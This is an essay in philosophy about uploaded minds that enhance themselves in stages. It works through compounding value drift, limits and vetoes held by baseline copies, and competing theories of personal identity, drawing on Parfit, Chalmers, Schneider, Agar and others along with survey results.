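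White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this cannot explain the mistake of a man who goes all the way to 1,000 without ever making a plan, since he has no plan to break. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman place the mistake in the whole series of choices. The man's aim of a life without much pain is vague enough that no single step defeats it, just as a writer can skip any particular day's typing and still finish a book. White accepts that this explains why going to 1,000 is irrational, but thinks the account is incomplete.

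White proposes that the self-torturer should follow the plan it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made it. An upload that is thirty steps into enhancement and has never set a limit could apply this by asking what limit would have been sensible. The self-torturer can answer that question himself because he still wants what he wanted at the start. An upload's values may have changed, so it might have to wake its baseline copy to get a reliable answer.

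### How small losses add up

Suppose each enhancement keeps 98 percent of the remaining agreement with the baseline self. The losses compound, like the yearly fading of psychological connections, so about 36 percent of the agreement remains after 50 steps and 13 percent after 100. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and agreement between two sets of values may not reduce to one number.

Someone who compares each stage with the previous one sees 98 percent agreement every time. Even a chain in which every mind is what Goertzel calls a close instance of the one before it could therefore end this way. Requiring at least 80 percent agreement with the baseline self would stop the process after 11 steps, because a twelfth would leave only 78 percent.

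Smaller steps do not necessarily help. If the woman cuts each enhancement in half, and each half keeps 99 percent, she can take 22 steps before reaching the floor, but they take her no further than 11 full ones. The extra pauses help only if she uses them to avoid some of the losses.

The calculation also assumes that later steps never restore what earlier ones removed, but real changes might partly cancel out. Suppose each step moves the importance she gives her family by one point on some scale. If every step moves it down, it is 100 points lower after 100 steps. If each step is equally likely to move it up or down, it is typically only about 10 points from where it started after 100 steps, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A limit of 20 points in either direction would stop the one-way change after 20 steps and the random change after an average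 of 400 steps.

Enhancement would probably produce both random and one-way changes, and the one-way changes could be hard to see. Suppose each step moves the value up or down by one point at random and also lowers it by a tenth of a point, perhaps because each gain in memory makes ordinary conversation slightly duller. The steady loss is too small to distinguish from the random change in any single step. After 100 steps it has reached 10 points, as much as the typical random change, and after 400 it is 40 points against about 20. Reviewers who looked only at the latest step would probably miss this loss, but they could find it by examining the whole series.

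Random change could still carry a person with many values a long way from where they began. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk along a line is certain to return eventually to its starting point. On a three-dimensional grid, the chance of returning is only about 34 percent, and it falls as the number of dimensions increases. If a hundred values drift independently, any one may return to its original level, but there is almost no chance that all will do so at once.

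### A society that approves of every change

Roger Dearnaley raised the same worry about whole societies in "What's Your P(WEIRD)?", a question he posted on LessWrong in February 2026. He assumes that people have built superintelligent AI that wants whatever they want, and that drugs, genetic engineering and brain implants let them change their own desires. The AI helps them change, adopts their new wishes and then helps with the next change. Dearnaley compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weathervane on its front points. Most people might endorse each step on reflection, even though the people at the start would have rejected everything after some early point. He puts the chance of this outcome at roughly 50 percent.

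One reader believed, much as Hume did, that learning cannot change terminal values, and expected people to refuse any other change in them. Dearnaley answered that people already pay for drugs that weaken their hunger. The reader saw this as just trading present pleasure for later benefits, which seems fair. Dearnaley's stronger example is that many religious people want to become better believers, which for them includes changing their deepest aims. He also doubted that anyone could sort human values neatly into terminal and instrumental ones.

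Another reader suggested that values change mainly because people find inconsistencies in them or come under outside pressure, so values would settle once those causes were gone. Dearnaley replied that cultures also change for reasons as arbitrary as fashion. Inherited human nature now pulls people back from the extremes, but it could not if people could edit it too.

Another objection was that a superintelligent AI would foresee the problem and prevent it. Dearnaley agreed that people could probably solve the problem if they planned for it before building the AI. Without that planning, he expected an AI that served people's current wishes to go along with each change. An intelligent upload might similarly measure its own drift very accurately and still not mind, because it would judge the result by its current values.

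A reader who hoped to become an upload proposed that uploads take guidance from the preferences of some biological humans, who would go on living in roughly natural conditions. Dearnaley thought this would slow value drift but might not stop it, because the biological humans could change too.

An anchor can be useful without being perfectly fixed. Suppose each pause reversed a tenth of the distance between the woman and her baseline self. A steady push of one point per step would never carry her more than 10 points away, however many steps she took, and random changes of one point would typically leave her only about 2 points away. But the pauses would also reverse improvements. If she had learned that a prejudice was unfounded, each pause would bring a little of it back. She would need to exempt changes for which she had good reasons, and somebody would have to judge whether those reasons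 were good.

### Whether the baseline self deserves the last word

A limit set by the baseline self is useful only if somebody enforces it against the later one. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, explains why the wife of his young Russian nobleman might do so. By middle age her husband has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the gift of land. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, unless something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to withhold. Nothing clouds the husband's judgement, but his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists, so nobody can release her. Parfit compares this to a promise made to someone, now dead, to help his children.

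In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses Parfit's reasoning against the young man. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. If the middle-aged husband is too different to release his wife, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. Twenty years would have changed the wife as well, so her promise may have lapsed. Beck adds that if the young man is as good as dead, she is his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. If the husband has changed only partly, he presumably keeps some right to release her.

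Beck's objection is a problem for a baseline self that wants a permanent veto. The more its successor differs from it, the more it will want the veto and the weaker its claim to one will be. But the objection also suggests that a strict limit may be easier to justify than a loose one, because at 80 percent agreement the baseline self is restraining someone who still shares most of its values, while at 13 percent it is controlling something close to a stranger.

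Perhaps neither the baseline self nor the enhanced one should have final authority. If value depends on what an ideally rational and informed version of a person would want, as in the theory Bostrom discusses, both could be wrong. A good procedure would then try to find out what that ideal version would want. Carlsmith had leaned towards a theory of this kind but came to doubt that it gives a single answer.

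One of his examples is an altruistic person who learns that a novel turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic. Should the ideal version of this person have read it? After reading it they would say yes, because they would think they had learned a better way to live, but beforehand they might call it brainwashing. We could use the person's present attitudes to determine which kind of reflection is ideal, but those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken. Using their ideal attitudes instead would make the theory circular.

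The theory would be stronger if each person's reflection led to the same values regardless of the order in which they encountered ideas and experiences. A comment in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers the possibility that reflection converges for each individual, so that people can reasonably treat the result as their real values. Uploading could allow a partial test, in which two copies of the woman go through the same enhancements in different orders, with different books and friends. If the copies ended up with very different values, her final values would depend heavily on accident. Similar values would be mildly encouraging, although the enhancements might have distorted both copies in the same way.

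Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless the person grants it, and that people have to create some of their values by choosing. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can explore all of space and time, make copies of itself and eventually build a civilisation. He would be strongly inclined to trust its advice at first, but would become less sure that it still spoke for him as it grew stranger. A baseline self could likewise give great weight to its next few stages and less to remote ones. The enhanced woman might also listen more to a copy from five steps back than to one from fifty. But if each stage trusts mainly its neighbours, nothing prevents the gradual slide in values that ruined Gandhi.

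### Limits, protected values and vetoes that expire

A fixed limit prevents that slide most directly. The baseline self chooses a minimum level of agreement, such as 80 percent, and trusted people or a secure program block any step that would take her below it. How capable she can become before reaching the limit depends on how much she gains from each step. If every step improves her abilities by 10 percent, she has to stop after 11 steps, when she is about 2.9 times as capable as she was at the start. A cured prejudice and a lost friendship also count against the limit in the same way, because both reduce agreement with the baseline self. She could reduce this problem by letting the baseline copy hear the reasons for each change and not counting the changes it accepts. The limit would then depend heavily on the copy's judgement, and a much more intelligent successor might persuade the copy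 of almost anything.

She could instead protect a few values and let the rest change. This fits better with what most people fear. She may be happy to lose her taste in music and most of her political opinions as long as she still loves her brother and tells the truth. Protecting only a few values also allows far more enhancement than freezing them all, with less risk of value lock-in.

But a protected value can survive and still lose its influence. Suppose everything she cares about adds up to 100 points, and her brother accounts for 10 of them. Enhancement then gives her many new interests, which raise the total to 1,000. She loves him as much as before, but he now has 1 percent of her concern instead of 10, and she may seldom find time to call. Protecting his share would keep the calls going, but then every new interest would have to increase her concern for him too. It may be more practical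 to protect the behaviour she cares about, such as a weekly conversation, and to have her brother report whether it still feels like a conversation.

A veto that expires better addresses Beck's objection. The baseline copy could, for example, block any step for the first twenty years and only give advice after that. This would protect the woman while inexperience is most likely to cause mistakes, without letting one version of her rule forever. But an upload that does not age can easily wait twenty years, and if enhancement steadily weakens her values, the veto will expire before most of the damage happens.

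She might replace the expired veto with one held by a more recent copy, and keep moving it forward. Suppose the copy from ten steps ago can block any change that would leave less than 80 percent agreement with it. If each step preserves 98 percent agreement, about 82 percent remains after ten steps, so this copy never objects. After 100 steps, only 13 percent agreement with the baseline self remains, even though every veto-holder has approved. The moving veto would block a sudden large change, but it would let slow drift continue indefinitely.

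A better compromise might be to let the original copy delay changes but not forbid them. If the copy objected to a step that took agreement below 80 percent, the woman would have to wait ten years, and could then take the step if she still wanted to. If the copy objected every time, reaching the hundredth step would require 89 delays, or 890 years. She could still end up with values that her baseline self would hate, but a copy who remembered why she used to call her brother would have warned her throughout that time.

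## Whether the enhanced mind is still the same person

A woman who reached her hundredth enhancement after all those delays might keep only 13 percent of her original values. She could still be the same person, as a cautious old man is the same person as the reckless boy he used to be. Or she could be someone new who has taken over the first woman's property and relationships. Philosophers have more closely studied a simpler case, in which a machine gradually replaces a brain without changing the person's thinking.

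### Replacing a brain 1 percent at a time

Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 percent of the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits that do exactly the same work. They replace another 1 percent every month, and after 100 months none of the original brain remains. The argument that Dave survives has two premises:

1. At every step, the man after the replacement is the same person as the man before it.
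2. If that is true of every step, the man with the wholly artificial brain is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. The first is harder to prove, but denying it means accepting that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person's life. The surgeons could also work one neuron at a time, and if losing a single neuron could be fatal, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone knowing.

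Chalmers also argues from the continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, and replacing one neuron never interrupts his experience, then a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last. It seems natural to say that this stream belongs to one person.

The main argument against survival starts from a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. Suppose Dave is scanned this way and an upload of him wakes in a computer. Most people would say that the man with the original brain is Dave and the upload is a copy. But if the upload is not Dave while that man is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn the upload into Dave. Chalmers thinks the best answer for an optimist is that Dave has divided in two and survives, in the sense that matters, as both. Chalmers himself leans towards optimism about a destructive scan but would hesitate to undergo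 one. He is reasonably confident that gradual replacement is a form of survival.

In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Ralph Stefan Weir objects to the inference that someone who survives one replacement would survive a hundred. He thinks he could survive having 1 percent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but not having his whole brain replaced with Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would do the neurons' work, but Weir replies that this difference helps only if continued functioning is what keeps a person in existence, which the argument was supposed to prove. His logic is right, but anyone who thinks Dave dies along the way has to accept that in some month a different person replaces him, remembers his whole life and never suspects that he isn't Dave.

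### Whether the speed of replacement matters

Many people would accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan that destroyed their brain. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this preference makes no sense if both procedures produce artificial brains that are identical atom for atom. They connect the two procedures through an intermediate case, in which a tiny device sits beside every neuron and one switch transfers the work of all the neurons to the devices at once.

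This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in where the new brain ends up. But even a device beside a neuron is 10 to 100 microns from it, so anyone who thinks distance matters must say how far is too far. Speed raises the same problem. Replacing the brain at 10,000 neurons a second would take about 100 days, and at a million a second about a day. Nobody can say at what rate the patient would start to die, and examining the finished brain could not reveal it. Wiley and Koene conclude that either all these procedures preserve the person or none does, and they think all do.

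The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the ordinary preference for gradual replacement by comparing people with other objects. A car that gets new parts over many years remains the same car, but if mechanics replace every part overnight, the owner gets a different one. Weber explains the difference by "immanent causation", in which a thing's earlier state causes its later state. Once a new part has worked alongside the others for a while, it becomes one of the old parts.

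Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, where a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part changes in each unit of time, 97 of the 100 parts that produce the next state are old. If five change, the figure is 85, and if ten change, it is 70. If 34 or more change, all the parts would be replaced before any new part had become old, and the figure would fall to zero. He thinks a person survives only if the physical system that runs their mind continues in this way. On this view, gradual replacement could preserve the person, but instant replacement and scan-and-copy could not.

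The weak point is how long a new part takes to become an old one. Weber says silicon neurons become old by taking part in the brain's work. Because neurons can fire many times a second, this might take only about a second. In that case, replacing the whole brain in an hour would count as very gradual, because only about one part in 3,600 would be new at any moment. If becoming old took a year, a procedure lasting 100 days would be as bad as an instant one. Weber accepts that in some borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether someone survives. He suggests people find this hard to believe because they picture survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience.

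Slow enhancement can still matter even if Wiley and Koene are right that speed is irrelevant to whether a person survives. Their argument compares procedures that end in identical brains, but a woman who spreads her enhancement over sixty years and reflects between steps may turn back after ten, or choose different changes from the ones she first planned. The pauses could therefore greatly affect what she becomes, even if they do nothing by themselves to keep her in existence.

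### Why the argument does not simply carry over to enhancement

Every step in Dave's case leaves his memories, habits and desires as they were, so after 100 months he differs from his old self only in what his brain is made of. Each enhancement, however, changes how the person thinks, and the changes accumulate. The premise that a step preserves the person could therefore be true of the first enhancement but false of the fiftieth.

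Chalmers discusses enhancement only briefly. He thinks it is reasonable to say that the original person survives if the changes come one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. This argument now relies on the chain of strong links between stages instead of identical functioning, so it is only as convincing as the view that such a chain is enough for survival. Philosophers disagree about that view. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favoured a psychological view of identity, 17 percent favoured a biological one, and 12 percent thought identity was a further fact beyond both. Many of the rest were undecided.

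*Future Minds*, by the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008), uses an old puzzle to show why psychological views of identity need a chain of memories. In 1785 Thomas Reid described a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he got as a boy, which he still remembered as an officer. If remembering makes people the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Philosophers usually fix this by counting a chain of overlapping memories as enough. That makes the general and the boy one person, but it would also let an upload enhance itself without limit and always count as the person who began.

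Schneider therefore asks which changes a person can survive in a single step. Deleting a few bad chess habits seems harmless, unlike erasing someone's childhood. She is unsure about the cases in between, such as erasing the memory of a bad relationship, adding a memory chip or gaining a new sense like a bat's echolocation. She considers the standard that a change is safe if it resembles the changes brains normally undergo. This might permit slightly faster learning, but it would be hard to extend to echolocation.

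Weber's account extends to enhancement more easily because it concerns the physical system rather than how it thinks. If engineers add new parts to a working mind a few at a time, the parts already there remain the majority after each addition. Adding 100 new parts at once to an object with 100 old ones, however, would cut the old parts' share to half.

Restoring an upload from a saved copy on another computer, however, is a form of scan-and-copy, since no part of the old system continues. Weber's view therefore has the awkward implication that if the woman undid a bad enhancement this way, she would die and a replica of her earlier self would wake up. She would avoid this if her working memory were set back to its old size while she kept running on the same machine.

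### Caring less about a more distant self

Parfit thought that people worry too much about whether a future person will be them, when what matters is how that person is related to them psychologically. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that someone can rationally care less about a part of their future if fewer direct psychological links connect them to it. An upload could therefore rationally care less about its later stages, even if each stage were closely linked to the next.

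A person who cares less about her later stages may still find enhancement worthwhile, depending on how fast the benefits grow. Suppose a woman's concern for each later stage is proportional to the share of links that remain, and each enhancement keeps 98 percent of them. If each enhancement also makes life 3 percent better, life at the fiftieth stage is about 4.4 times as good as now. She cares about that stage only 36 percent as much, so it counts for about 1.6 times as much as her present life. If each enhancement makes life only 1 percent better, the fiftieth stage counts for about 0.6 times as much. Going further is worth it to her only if each enhancement improves life by more than about 2.04 percent.

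Bernard Williams gave the best reason to doubt that people's concern for their future selves fades as psychological links weaken. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), he imagined hearing that someone would torture him tomorrow, but that he would lose all his memories first. The memory loss would hardly comfort him, and it might frighten him more. If people would fear pain that comes after they lose every memory, their concern for themselves does not seem to depend on how many links remain.

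A follower of Parfit could answer that fearing pain after a drastic mental change is a habit, useful in a world where nobody's mind changes that much overnight. Pain may also be a special case, since it can hurt people whatever their character. Enhancement often brings benefits such as understanding more music, and it is less obvious that a woman would want these for a successor who shared almost none of her tastes or memories.

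### Ending one's life without noticing

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider warns of a worse danger than fading concern: people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. The main theories of identity set different limits on what a person can survive, and nobody knows which is right. If people are their brains, replacing too much of the brain kills them, however well the mind works afterwards. Another theory is that people are patterns of memory and thought, in which case changing the pattern too much is fatal.

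Schneider also argues that a pattern cannot be all there is to a person. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has his mind copied into an android to escape a brain tumour. He expects to wake up as the android but finds himself still in the scanner and still dying. The android has his pattern, but it is someone else. Schneider suggests that remaining the same person might also require following a continuous path through space, as Jake does when he leaves the laboratory and the android does not. If so, people could not survive by having their brains scanned into a computer.

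Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 selling a product called Merge, which gradually augments a customer's mental functions and moves them to remote computers over five years. If people are their brains, the customer dies at some point during this process, even though it is gradual. Nothing would reveal the death, because whoever was left would remember buying the product and would sincerely claim to be the customer. Turner and Schneider recommend adding to the biological brain without replacing any of it. They would also require sellers to explain the dispute about identity to customers, as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

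One objection is that a death nobody could detect is not worth fearing. If a successor could have all of someone's memories and affections and still be a different person, the same might happen to everyone each night during sleep. Schneider could reasonably answer that sleepers survive the night on almost any theory of personal identity, because they keep the same brain and nearly the same memories and character. Far fewer theories imply that a person survives an upload that changes both their hardware and their personality.

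The philosopher John Danaher makes a more practical reply in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), which is about Nicholas Agar's similar warning. He argues that for someone who will otherwise die, even a small chance of surviving through radical enhancement may be worth taking. This argument is persuasive for a man like Jake Sullivan, but much weaker for an upload that does not age and can stay alive by refusing the next enhancement. It would be stronger again if competition left unenhanced uploads unable to pay for their hardware.

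### Memories that no longer seem worth recalling

Agar's own argument, as Danaher summarises it for the think tank IEET, is about how people remember their lives. The brain stores only an outline of events and fills in the rest from what the person knows and cares about now. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot late in life that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan still had the outlines of those years, but that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed much of the knowledge he needed to fill them in.

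Radical enhancement, which raises an ability far beyond anything humans have had, might interfere in another way. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometres, but a posthuman might find the same ride as trivial as a walk to the shops and never think of it again. Agar's example is Anaplian, a woman from a technologically backward world in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who gains extraordinary powers and cares less and less about who she used to be. Agar claims only that the risk of this is serious enough to make radical enhancement unwise, not that it is certain to happen.

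Better storage would not remove the risk. An upload could keep a perfect recording of every conversation with her brother and still come to find them all dull. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, devices that automatically record a person's experiences. If identity depends on memory, these could strengthen someone's links with their past. But on the narrative view of identity, people must also make sense of their lives as a story. A device that wrote the story for them might weaken their identity even as it preserved the facts.

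Agar's argument seems to treat not bothering to remember something as being unable to remember it. Most adults seldom think about what they did at nine, but they could recall some of it if a friend asked, and nobody thinks the child has died. Danaher also asks why someone could not become posthuman gradually, with a strong link between each stage and the next. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, answers that people should try to prevent dementia even when it comes on slowly.

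This shows that a gradual change can still be a bad one, but Danaher asked whether the person would survive it. Most families of people with dementia believe that the patient is still their mother or husband, however much they grieve. The comparison therefore supports Agar's more modest claim that a future can lose its value for someone even if they live to see it. He says there is nothing inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that his own values give him reason not to become either. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* offers a similar explanation of why enhancement might put people off. Many people think of certain relationships as part of who they are, so the prospect of feeling differently about them makes an enhanced life less attractive.

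Another of Agar's objections applies directly to enhancement in stages. He defines adulthood as the time when a person can make final plans for their life. Children's plans are provisional because the adults they become will understand more, which is why parents don't let eight-year-olds marry. A woman who expects to be far more intelligent in ten years would have to treat her marriage and her career as provisional too. Her more intelligent successor would be in the same position if another enhancement lay ahead, so she might never reach adulthood.

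Danaher thinks this definition favours Agar from the start, because it makes adulthood a stage that nobody could have reason to go beyond. He also doubts that any one stage of a life has authority over the others. Leaving the number of stages open does have the drawback raised in the objection, since a person who always expects to be overruled may find it hard to commit to anything. Setting a final stage in advance, or protecting a few commitments from review, would reduce this problem. Agar also worries that there would be nobody who had been through the change to guide people as parents guide children. Danaher replies that the first person to become posthuman could guide the next, but this would not help the first.

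### Weir's dilemma

Weir objects that people who hope to become posthuman rely on two incompatible views of what a person is. On the intuitive view, the question of whether some future person will be you always has a definite answer, which does not reduce to facts about brains or memories. It might depend on something like a soul. On the other view, which Parfit held, a person survives much as a nation does. Historians can know everything about how England changed in 1066 and still disagree about whether it was the same nation afterwards, because the answer depends partly on what they choose to mean by "the same nation".

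If the intuitive view is right, people have every reason to want to survive, but they can't find out whether they would survive as posthumans, because nobody knows how to tell whether a soul persists through an enhancement. If Parfit's view is right, an enhancement that preserved enough psychological links would count as survival. But Parfit argued that survival in this thin sense is not what matters. Suppose technicians upload a woman's mind to one computer, and she survives as the upload. If they also load it onto a second computer, neither upload can be her, since they are two people with equal claims to be her. It would be absurd for her to dread the second copy as much as death when both uploads would have everything she hoped for. So it seems she should not care very much whether a future person is strictly her. That removes the usual reason for becoming posthuman, which is to escape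 death and enjoy the results oneself.

Ernest Sosa would resist the last step. Someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should not stop loving cubes. Similarly, someone who learns that survival is just psychological continuity should start to value that continuity. Weir prefers to compare survival to amethyst. Someone who values amethyst because they think it prevents drunkenness can reasonably value it less after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

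Sosa's comparison seems closer for most people. The amethyst's owner wanted to stay sober and will not, but a woman who stops believing in a soul still expects to wake up tomorrow, remember today and call her brother, and those may be most of what she wanted from surviving. Parfit thought people could reasonably either accept or deny that psychological continuity gives them special reason to care about their futures.

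The dilemma is also less serious for someone who wants enhancement mainly for something other than her own benefit. If the woman wants someone to go on looking after her brother as she does, a successor with her memories and affections could do that whether or not it was her. Weir accepts that a reason of this kind could be coherent for some enhancements, though he finds the idea of leaving behind a replica of himself unsettling.

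He argues that both views favour modest enhancement. On the intuitive view, people should change as little as possible because they cannot tell which changes would end them. On Parfit's view, people who value psychological links should choose enhancements that keep as many of them as possible. Both are reasons to keep the total change small, which taking small steps does not ensure.

### What people count as the same person

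In five experiments published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people without philosophical training treated moral traits as more essential to being the same person than any other part of the mind. In one experiment, participants read about a man who had received a partial brain transplant after an accident. They were less inclined to say he was still himself if he had lost his moral conscience than if he had lost his memories or his ability to recognise objects. Across the experiments, memory mattered a fair amount, and perception mattered little more than physical traits.

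In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols tested the idea on real cases by questioning 248 people whose relative or partner had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour. Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory, at least at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mostly affects movement. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed to have changed most as people, and those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis least. In the study's statistical model, moral change was the main reason that patients no longer seemed themselves, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The data came from relatives' reports and could not prove causation, but they suggest that an upload's family would mind a loss of kindness much more than the fading memories that worry Agar.

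Whether a change is for better or worse also seems to matter. Kevin Tobia (2015) had people read about a man whose character changed after a brain injury like that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker who survived an iron rod through his head. In one version a kind man became cruel, and in the other a cruel man became kind. People were more likely to say the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel. If this also applies to enhancement, friends who think an upload has improved will tend to say she is still herself.

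For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues invited 46 people who work on preserving the dead for future revival to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did. One question was whether an ideal emulation of their own brain would be a genuine revival that continued their experience. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards yes, including 13 who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 percent) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The group was small and already had unusual hopes for the technology. The question was also about a faithful copy, so the answers do not show whether they would expect to survive a long series of enhancements.

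Philosophers are less optimistic about surviving a machine that destroys a person and builds a copy elsewhere. In a 2009 survey, slightly more chose survival than death, but in a later survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40 percent chose death and 35 percent survival. The 2009 answers depended heavily on the respondent's theory of personal identity. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, and supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

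None of this settles what identity is, partly because "the same person" has two meanings in ordinary speech. *Enhancement and Identity* reports that people often blur them. A woman whose husband has dementia may say he is not the man she married without thinking she is a widow. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that studies like Strohminger and Nichols's measure how similar people think someone is to their earlier self, not whether they think one person has replaced another. Tobia's result fits this well, because it would be very odd if a man could survive becoming kind but not an equally large change in the other direction.

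The opinions of uploads and their friends would not settle whether the original person had survived. Joseph Corabi and Schneider point out that friends would also accept a replica they could not tell from the original. A faithful emulation would repeat what the original person already believed about uploading. A practitioner in the 2025 survey observed that an emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn what it was.

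### What staged enhancement achieves on each view

If people are biological organisms, no upload is the person whose brain it came from, so enhancing the upload in stages cannot preserve that person. If people are their brains or some other continuing physical system, whether the original person survives depends mainly on the method of uploading. Someone who uploaded by gradual replacement might still exist, and could then survive enhancements that added new parts slowly to a running system. A destructive scan would already have killed the original person. The upload would be a new person, who could also preserve itself by adding new parts slowly.

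Enhancing a mind in stages helps most if survival consists in psychological continuity. One large change might break the chain of strong psychological connections, while a hundred small ones could preserve it, and a woman enhanced this way would still be the same person at the end. But surviving in this sense guarantees little about what she will value, and she could stop loving her brother.

Parfit thought it reasonable to care about direct psychological links. For someone who does, dividing a change into stages preserves nothing unless she uses the pauses to keep the total change small. On the narrative view, the pauses are useful because they give her time to understand what has happened and fit it into her account of her life. If there is no self, as some Buddhists believe, she has no survival to protect and can judge each stage by what the resulting mind would value and do.

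If identity depends on a soul or some other further fact, neither she nor her saved copy could tell during a pause whether she had survived the last step. She could only stop early, hoping that a smaller total change was less likely to have ended her life.
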